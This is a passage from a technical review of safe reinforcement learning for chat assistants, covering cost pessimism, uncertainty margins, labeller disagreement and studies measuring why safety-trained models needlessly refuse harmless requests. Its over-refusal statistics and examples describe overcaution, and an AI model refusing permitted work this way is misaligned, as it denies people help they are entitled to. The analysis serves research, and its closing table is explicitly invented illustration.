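The system begins by repeating the known safe policy until it has a good estimate of that policy's cost. It then follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Data from each episode shrink the margins.

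If the margins are wide enough, the true cost never exceeds the pessimistic estimate, which never exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this holds in every episode. They also show that the total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The limit applies to an episode's expected cost, so the system can still try a policy that might exceed it, if it does so rarely enough. Suppose the safe policy costs 1, an untried policy has a pessimistic cost of 9 and the limit is 5. The system can then follow the untried policy up to half the time. If the safe policy cost 4, it could do so only a fifth of the time. A safe policy whose cost is far below the limit therefore allows faster learning. The guarantee doesn't rule out harm in an individual episode.

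In practice, OptPess-LP can be too cautious to learn. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented it and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long periods. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, adds optimism about where actions lead by planning with the most favourable possibility consistent with the data. In a three-state test problem and a simulation of media streaming, both algorithms stayed within the limit, but DOPE lost much less reward. An algorithm without pessimism about cost repeatedly exceeded the limit.

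Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, obtained better results by narrowing the margin, because an unnecessarily wide margin excludes policies with high rewards. Their proof also shows how long the system may need to repeat the safe policy at the start. Halving the gap between that policy's cost and the limit makes this initial period about four times as long.

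### When the known safe policy is to refuse

Refusing everything is an obvious safe policy for a chat assistant. Refusals usually have costs far below zero, so the gap that helps these algorithms learn would be wide. But the algorithms also rely on counts of how often the system has tried each action, and an assistant has so many possible answers that it has never given most of them. It would need a way to apply what it learned from one answer to similar ones.

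A more serious problem is that refusing to answer provides no evidence of how harmful the answer would have been. If the cost model is frozen, no other evidence arrives to narrow the margins. OptPess-LP, which relies on its safe policy for a long time, would then permanently refuse any question whose useful answers all have upper bounds on harm above the limit. Only the rule's pessimism about harm remains useful, because its optimism about helpfulness would favour overrated answers.

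*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar failure in a simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually had a low cost but occasionally a very high one, while the long route had a fixed, acceptable cost. A system trained to avoid high costs sometimes took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored too little to correct the mistake. An assistant behaves similarly when it refuses a question that it could have answered safely with a longer, more careful response.

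The proposed solution, ORAC, uses one policy to gather data and another to act on what the system has learned. The first policy is optimistic about reward and cost, and uses disagreement among several cost models to find actions that might have a lower cost than estimated. The second policy is cautious. ORAC found the long route, but it doesn't guarantee that costs stay within the limit while it explores.

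This division works better for language models than for mazes, because a developer can have an answer judged without sending it to a user. A labeller can read the pond powder advice without anyone following it. Developers can therefore explore much more boldly than in robotics, as long as the answers go only to labellers. Du and colleagues propose a bonus for poorly covered answers that works this way, and they prove that it removes their method's dependence on what the original data covered.

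### When people disagree about harm

More labels don't settle every doubt. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement over safety labels, and each needs a different response:

- Some labellers make mistakes, such as marking a safe answer as unsafe because the prompt was alarming. Better instructions and checks can reduce this.
- The rules may be ambiguous. An answer might decline a request but explain how to search for the information. The developer has to decide how such answers count.
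- People may hold different values, for instance about whether information on sexual behaviour is acceptable. Neither better instructions nor more labels would make them agree.

The paper's examples come from language models acting as labellers, so they illustrate the causes without showing how common each is among people.

*PluriHarms* (2026) reports growing support for treating disagreement among labellers as a sign of differing values. Traditional methods treat it as noise and average it out. If 30% of labellers call an answer harmful, its cost on Safe RLHF's scale is about −0.85, so it counts as harmless. A developer who wanted no more than 10% of labellers to object would need to cap each answer's cost at about −2.2.

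A wider uncertainty margin makes sense only when the cost models' scores differ because they lack relevant data. When the models agree that labellers are divided, the developer has to choose how much objection to accept.

### A wider margin for worse harm

None of the methods above makes the margin depend on how bad a mistake would be. A simple calculation shows why it should. Suppose an answer brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a loss L if it is harmful, and a refusal brings neither. If p is the probability of harm, answering is better than refusing when

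(1 − p) · B > p · L, or p < B / (B + L)

The worse the possible harm, the lower the acceptable probability. If the cost models' errors follow a bell curve, each probability corresponds to a margin in standard deviations. The last column applies these margins to an answer with an average cost of −2 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Margin | Upper bound |
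|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 1.28 | −0.7 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.33 | +0.3 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | +1.1 |

With a limit of zero, the assistant could give this answer about a harmonium, where a mistake wastes an afternoon, but not about a dose of medicine. A single margin for both subjects would be too strict for harmoniums or too lax for medicine.

The developer needs a separate estimate of severity for this, because Safe RLHF's costs mix how bad an answer is with how sure the model is that it is bad. The severity estimate can also be wrong. If a classifier rated every mention of toxic gas as potentially severe, the sticker plan would get the widest margin even though its advice is ordinary.

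The widest margins are the least trustworthy. Five cost models can't reliably tell a 1% chance of harm from a 0.1% chance, and guard models' confident mistakes suggest that large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. For the most severe harms, expert review is probably safer than using a larger multiple of a poorly known standard deviation.

### Labelling doubtful answers instead of penalizing them

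New labels can reduce the cost model's uncertainty, which a penalty leaves unchanged. Suppose an ensemble gives the harmonium advice an average cost of −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding a margin of one standard deviation puts the upper bound at +0.5. The developer then asks three people to rate the advice's harm on the same scale, and their ratings average −1. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, combining the ratings with the ensemble's estimate reduces the standard deviation to 0.9. The upper bound falls just below zero, so the assistant can give the advice.

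Labels are most useful where they could change the decision. An answer whose cost is uncertain can go ahead without a label if its upper bound is far below the limit, and an answer that every cost model rates as dangerous can stay excluded. Labels are worth collecting for answers like this one, whose average cost is within the limit but whose upper bound is above it.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) tests a similar idea for ordinary preference comparisons. A small model judges most pairs of answers and passes the uncertain ones to a larger, more expensive language model. With the same number of calls to the larger model, this gave more accurate judgements than passing on random pairs, and training a policy on the judgements also gave better results. The uncertainty estimates must have identified some of the small model's mistakes, though they may not do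 so for harm.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified and had people relabel them on a four-point harm scale that included "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful". Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score on held-out tests from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The gain is small, but it came without adding any prompts.

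The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is unsurprising, since the researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. A developer who sends doubtful answers to labellers should therefore expect them to disagree, and should ask several people about each answer.

Checking only doubtful answers would also miss the cost model's confident mistakes. If every member of an ensemble gives the payment-app fraud a cost of −3, its upper bound is low and nobody reviews it. Developers can look for these mistakes by also labelling a random sample of answers. If 1% of the answers that the cost model rates as safe are harmful, a random sample of 300 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the same chance would take about 300,000 labels, so developers also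 need people who try to provoke rare harms.

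## Do separate harm costs still produce needless refusals?

A separate harm cost can still lead to needless refusals if the cost model confidently rates harmless answers as dangerous. Several recent studies measure needless refusals, but only one examines Safe RLHF's cost model, and none includes an uncertainty penalty.

### What do over-refusal tests measure?

Most of these studies use XSTest, a test by Paul Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 harmful prompts, because without them an assistant that answered everything would get a perfect score.

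OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, contains benign prompts that seem toxic, in categories such as privacy, violence and self-harm. Its subset OR-Bench-Hard contains the prompts closest to the line between safe and unsafe.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) identifies refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which takes little compute but misses evasive answers that use none of them. *Refuse without Refusal* uses a language model to judge each answer and counts partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures. The model's verdicts agreed well with human ones. Because the two studies score answers differently, their refusal rates aren't comparable.

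Both benchmarks test how assistants respond to alarming wording in questions about ordinary subjects, such as blowing up a balloon. They don't test unfamiliar content. An assistant could answer every harmless prompt in XSTest and still refuse a harmless question about repairing a 1930s harmonium, because the scoring models may have been trained on nothing like it.

### A cost model that objects to nearly everything

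CS-RLHF, the method with a fixed penalty above the harm limit, has its own cost model. The researchers trained this model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. They deliberately included harmless answers that contain alarming words.

For *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, they had both cost models rate the two policies' answers to XSTest, and combined the results as

score = 0.7 · (correct on harmless prompts / 250) + 0.3 · (correct on harmful prompts / 200)

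The numbers of correct ratings on harmless and harmful prompts are in brackets:

| Who rated the answers | Safe RLHF's answers | CS-RLHF's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 0.07 (18 and 14) | 0.32 (86 and 51) |
| CS-RLHF's cost model | 0.91 (225 and 187) | 0.96 (241 and 193) |
| People | 0.89 (221 and 179) | 0.92 (225 and 191) |

The first two rows describe the cost models, not how often the policies refuse. Safe RLHF's cost model got only 14 of the 200 harmful prompts right. A model that rates almost everything as unsafe would do well on those prompts if "correct" meant rating the answer as unsafe, so "correct" probably means rating a refusal as safe. If so, the cost model rated refusals as unsafe about as often as it did useful answers.

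Raising every answer's cost equally, refusals included, doesn't change how the answers rank if the multiplier λ is fixed, although Safe RLHF raises λ in response. The main question is whether the cost model gives a refusal a lower cost than a good answer to the same prompt, and the XSTest scores don't measure that.

The human ratings suggest that the policy behaved much better than its cost model's score implies. People marked 221 of Safe RLHF's 250 answers to harmless prompts as correct. If "correct" means that the policy properly answered the prompt, it needlessly refused at most 29 prompts, or about 12%. In another test, a human expert reviewed the Safe RLHF answers that CS-RLHF's cost model had passed. The expert confirmed that 714 were safe and found 93% of those helpful, compared with 94% for CS-RLHF's own answers.

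The results for Safe RLHF's cost model are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Dai and colleagues reported that the final version classified 86% of answers correctly. When the CS-RLHF researchers tested it on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, it caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. The CS-RLHF cost model, retrained on Safe RLHF's data for this comparison, was 97% accurate.

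Peng and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 91% of Beaver-v1's answers harmless. The cost model rated only 94 of Safe RLHF's answers harmless when the CS-RLHF researchers tested it on 1,000 other prompts. The different prompts may explain some of the gap, but training had pushed the policy towards answers that this kind of cost model rates as safe. A shift in the zero line between safe and harmful scores would produce the same pattern of no missed harms and many false alarms. The CS-RLHF researchers may have used a different version of the cost model or converted its scores differently, so the extreme figures need independent replication.

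### Do alarming words explain the false alarms?

The CS-RLHF researchers believe that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer says that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gives this answer a cost of 0.80, where scores above zero count as harmful. CS-RLHF's model gives it 0.05 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

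In another example, a user wants sensitive information from government databases. The assistant refuses and warns that social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) is dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model gives this refusal a cost of 0.70. If scores like this are common, training could push a policy toward stock refusals over ones that explain the danger.

Both examples fit the keyword explanation, but the researchers selected them, and the scores are only mildly bad. Under the earlier reading of Safe RLHF's scale, a cost of 0.80 means about a 69% chance that a labeller would call the answer harmful. A firmer test would be to replace the alarming words without changing the meaning and check whether the cost falls.

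### Can ranking push a harmless answer over the line?

Their other explanation concerns comparisons between harmless answers. Suppose answer 1 is very safe and answer 2 is harmless but slightly less safe. The ranking term pushes answer 2's cost above answer 1's, while answer 2's "safe" label pulls its cost below zero. The researchers argue that the ranking term can outweigh the label because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. For example, five answers have five labels but ten possible pairs.

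In their counterexample, the cost of answer 1 stays fixed at c₁ = −0.9. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on c₂, the cost of answer 2, is

−N · log σ(c₂ − c₁) − K · log σ(−c₂)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

K · σ(c₂) = N · (1 − σ(c₂ − c₁))

At c₂ = 0.1, this requires N to be about twice K. Five answers give exactly that ratio, so the researchers conclude that a harmless answer can have a positive cost.

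The counterexample doesn't match Safe RLHF's loss, however. In that loss, every comparison comes with a classification term for each of its two answers, so extra comparisons can't outnumber the labels. If answers 1 and 2 appear together in N comparisons, the condition becomes

N · σ(c₂) = N · (1 − σ(c₂ − c₁)), which gives c₂ = c₁ / 2

With c₁ at −0.9, c₂ is −0.45, which is well below zero, no matter how many comparisons there are. Keeping c₁ fixed also exaggerates the problem, because training could instead satisfy the ranking term by lowering c₁, and a lower c₁ would fit answer 1's "safe" label better.

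A second worked example in the paper gets a large loss for a pair that the cost model ordered correctly, because the calculation puts the safer answer where Safe RLHF's loss function has the more harmful one. With the answers in the right places, the loss is only about 0.44.

Ranking can still contribute to needless refusals when an answer's cost stays below zero. It raises the cost of answer 2 towards zero, and because Safe RLHF rewards answers for being safer than they need to be, training can favour a refusal at −0.9 over a useful answer at −0.45.

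### A broad definition of unsafe

CS-RLHF's cost model avoids ranking, but its labels create another risk of over-refusal. The researchers label an answer unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intent. They say they put absolute safety first and leave intent for later work.

The answer to the novelist counts as safe partly because it doesn't explain anything about locks. A description detailed enough to use in the book might count as unsafe. OpenAI's safe-completion training, by comparison, allows a broad overview of such subjects.

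One of the paper's sample answers shows how a reply can be rated safe and still be useless. The prompt asks how to launder money through a business. CS-RLHF's policy replies that this is impossible because it is illegal, and the researchers mark the reply safe. But people do launder money through businesses, and the reply would misinform someone training bank staff to spot it.

The researchers wrote the labelling rule, built the cost model and ran the comparison themselves. XSTest is an outside benchmark they didn't train on, which makes the result more credible. But it tests the skill they trained the model for, which is recognising harmless requests that contain alarming words.

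### How training examples teach a model to refuse

Needless refusals can also arise without a cost model. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned language models to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They suspected that the models also learned to refuse the harmless parts of the harmful requests.

To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version to be less and less like the original. At the furthest step, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was about obtaining documents safely from an office.

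The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests. In the loss, α is the weight on the harmful examples and 1 − α is the weight on the harmless ones.

| Request | Before safety training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Furthest from the original | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

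The column for α = 0.2 is the most informative. With α at 1, harmless examples had no weight, so nothing in training discouraged the model from refusing everything.

The model refused most often when a harmless request closely resembled its harmful training data. An uncertainty penalty would produce the opposite pattern, because it grows as an answer becomes less like the training data. These refusals are therefore a different problem from the one the harmonium advice illustrates.

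Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training examples, paired with helpful answers. Just 248 of these worked better than about 22,000 general instructions:

| | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals of school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Successful attacks, range over three tests | 80–86% | 0–1.4% | 2.1–8.0% |

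The paper says its method brings refusals below the original level, but in its own results on OR-Bench-Hard, the model still refused more than three times as often as before safety training. It also let through somewhat more attacks than the version trained with general instructions.

The model trained with general instructions refused nearly all of the maths problems, even though they contain nothing alarming. Safety training can evidently cause refusals on prompts very different from those in XSTest.

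The wording of the refusals matters too. For *Refuse without Refusal*, the researchers trained four small language models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed only the responses. Some contained a stock refusal, some gave only the reasons against the request, and some had both. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were:

| Responses to harmful training requests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
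|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reasons | 44% | 4% |

The harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct, one of two safety benchmarks in the study. On the other benchmark, all five versions complied with between 2% and 4% of requests. Leaving out the stock refusal therefore greatly reduced over-refusal while making the model slightly less safe.

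The last row is surprising because "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal. Perhaps the model learns that a fixed opening signals a warning, and then uses that opening for any request that looks similar. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 55%, which suggests that repetition causes part of the problem.

A further experiment tested keywords directly, using five words that included "shoot" and "drug". For each word, the researchers trained a model on about 51 responses to requests containing that word, which began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. The rest of the training responses gave only reasons. The researchers then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for its word.

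When stock refusals were attached to "shoot", the model answered 72% of the harmless requests containing the word, compared with 88% when no response had a stock refusal. The rate fell by 12 points for "steal", ten for "drug" and six for "kill". It fell by 24 points for "money", but most of that drop had another cause, because the rate fell by 18 points when the stock refusals were attached to any of the other words.

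This is better evidence of keyword sensitivity than the lock-picking example, because the researchers changed only which training responses had the stock refusal. But they trained a policy by imitation, so the result doesn't show that a cost model trained on comparisons learns the same shortcut.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Reinforcement learning with a safety reward can also cause over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, worked with a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. They hoped that considering the dangerous reading of an ambiguous request would help the model recognize when the request was harmless.

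They measured how often the model resisted attacks and how often it answered harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from XSTest and two similar collections. They combined the two rates as

combined score = √((attacks resisted² + harmless prompts answered²) / 2)

| Rewards on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards, added together for the whole output | 0.910 |
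| Both rewards, each applied only to its own part | 0.930 |

Kim and Kumar found that keeping the rewards for reasoning and for the answer separate worked better than adding them. This is encouraging for separate scores in general, but they did not separate harm from uncertainty.

The combined score also isn't a refusal rate, and for the same average it is higher when results are uneven. A model that resisted every attack and answered 80% of the harmless prompts would score 0.906, while a model with 90% on both would score 0.900. We therefore can't tell from a gain of 0.02 how many needless refusals disappeared.

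### Worse answers without a refusal

Refusal counts miss answers that comply but tell the user less. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with altered copies that no longer tended to refuse. Both answered 300 harmless prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, in English and five other languages, and a language model chose the more helpful answer from each pair. Yoon and colleagues call the altered copy's win rate the "safety cost", which is unrelated to the harm cost in Safe RLHF.

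In three of the four models, the safety cost was generally higher in other languages than in English. In a check of three models, the original models won 68% of comparisons in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean.

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals accounted for most of the difference between languages. On XSTest and ordinary OR-Bench, refusal rates often differed very little, but the gap in helpfulness remained. When both versions answered, the most common reasons for preferring one answer were that it was more practical or covered more. Counting only refusals would have missed most of that gap.

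The original models still won most comparisons, so these figures don't show that safety training made answers worse overall. The comparison between languages is more useful, although altering the copies might have hurt their performance more in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues checked for this on ordinary tasks and found only small differences.

They also trained two copies of a smaller model that differed only in 20,000 of their training examples. One copy got English safety examples and the other got ordinary instructions in several languages. On the harmless test prompts, the copy without safety examples won 57.9% of comparisons in English but 41.6% on average in four other languages. The safety examples apparently made the model less helpful in English, though the extra ordinary instructions may have contributed to the difference.

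The fourth large model, Qwen3, showed the same reversal, with a higher safety cost in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that didn't take effect in other languages. A less familiar language can therefore make a model either more cautious or less. But translation changes only the wording of a request, so the study doesn't show how an unfamiliar subject affects a model's caution.

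### Which cause does the evidence support?

Of the explanations for needless refusals, training data has the strongest support. Changing the training examples changed how often models refused harmless prompts in the experiments by Xue and colleagues and in *Refuse without Refusal*. Mu and colleagues' results with a reward model also support this explanation, since adding examples of bad refusals stopped their policy from refusing every safe prompt.

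Confident errors by the cost model are plausible but less well established. CS-RLHF found a great many false alarms, but its figures conflict with earlier ones, and the policy trained with Safe RLHF's cost model seems to have answered most harmless prompts anyway. Replacing only the cost model with one that had fewer false alarms raised the share of safe answers to a set of CS-RLHF's own prompts from 64.0% to 75.3%, but the share of those safe answers that were also helpful fell from about 93% to 87%.

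There is no direct evidence on uncertainty penalties. None of the training methods in these studies deducts points because a scoring model is unsure, so such a penalty can't have caused the refusals the studies report. The studies also don't show that adding one would be harmless.

The causes can overlap, because a cost model is also trained on labelled examples and could learn to treat filing cabinets as a sign of burglary.

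A developer with an ensemble could investigate a needless refusal by scoring the useful answer that the assistant should have given:

| Harm scores of the useful answer | Likely cause of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Average clearly above zero, with close agreement | Confident error by the cost models |
| Average below zero, upper bound above zero | The margin for uncertainty about harm |
| Average and upper bound both below zero | Training examples, a penalty on uncertain helpfulness, or credit for excess safety |

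To separate the causes in the last row, the developer could retrain the policy twice, once without the helpfulness penalty and once with a harm cost that gives no credit below zero. If the refusal persisted both times, the training examples would be the most likely cause.

### An experiment that crosses harm with familiarity

None of these studies varies harm and familiarity independently. To do so, researchers could choose 60 subjects, from instrument repair to payment apps, and write both harmless and harmful requests about each. They would randomly withhold half of the subjects from the reward and cost models' training data, then repeat the experiment withholding the other half. Each subject would be familiar in one round and unfamiliar in the other, so a difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects couldn't come from some subjects being harder.

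Alarming words should be equally common in familiar and unfamiliar requests. Otherwise, the researchers might mistake a reaction to wording for a reaction to novelty. They should also check that the scoring models disagree more about the withheld subjects than about the others. If the models don't, withholding the data hasn't made those subjects unfamiliar enough to test the penalty.

They would then train four kinds of policy from the same starting model:

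| Where the penalty falls | Helpfulness reward | Quantity that the harm limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Neither score | Average score | Average cost |
| Helpfulness | Average score − λ · variance | Average cost |
| Harm | Average score | Average cost + margin |
| Both | Average score − λ · variance | Average cost + margin |

"Average" here means the average over an ensemble for one answer. Each answer would have to meet the limit separately, and costs below zero would earn no credit, so very safe refusals wouldn't hide the effect of the penalties.

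People who know the subject should judge how informative the answers are, without knowing which policy wrote them. They could check whether an answer contains enough correct information for the user to do what they asked about. A refusal would fail this test, and so would a polite answer that leaves out the useful part. A separate panel should judge harm, because we couldn't use the cost models' scores to find the important mistakes those models make about harm.

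The researchers must compare policies at equal harm, because a policy with a looser limit will probably give more informative answers just by taking more risks. They would therefore train each kind of policy at several strengths of the harm limit, so that they could compare versions for which the panel judges the same share of answers harmful, say 2%. They should report harm on familiar and unfamiliar requests separately, since two policies with the same overall rate could give harmful answers to different kinds of request.

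The main result would be the extra loss on unfamiliar subjects:

extra loss = (fall in informative answers on unfamiliar harmless requests) − (fall on familiar harmless requests)

Both falls are measured against the policy with no uncertainty penalty. Invented results might look like this:

| Where the penalty falls | Informative answers, familiar | Informative answers, unfamiliar | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
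| Neither score | 80% | 70% | – |
| Helpfulness | 78% | 55% | 13 points |
| Harm | 79% | 66% | 3 points |
| Both | 77% | 50% | 17 points |

In this example, the penalty on helpfulness causes most of the loss in novel but harmless cases. If the penalty on harm caused an equally large loss, it would probably be because the cost models' uncertainty rises with any kind of novelty, dangerous or not.

The researchers would need about 370 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point loss at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 3-point loss would take about 6,600. Several requests about one subject aren't independent, and training runs vary, so the actual numbers would be higher. A modest experiment could therefore reveal a large loss from either penalty, but it couldn't establish that a penalty on harm causes no loss.
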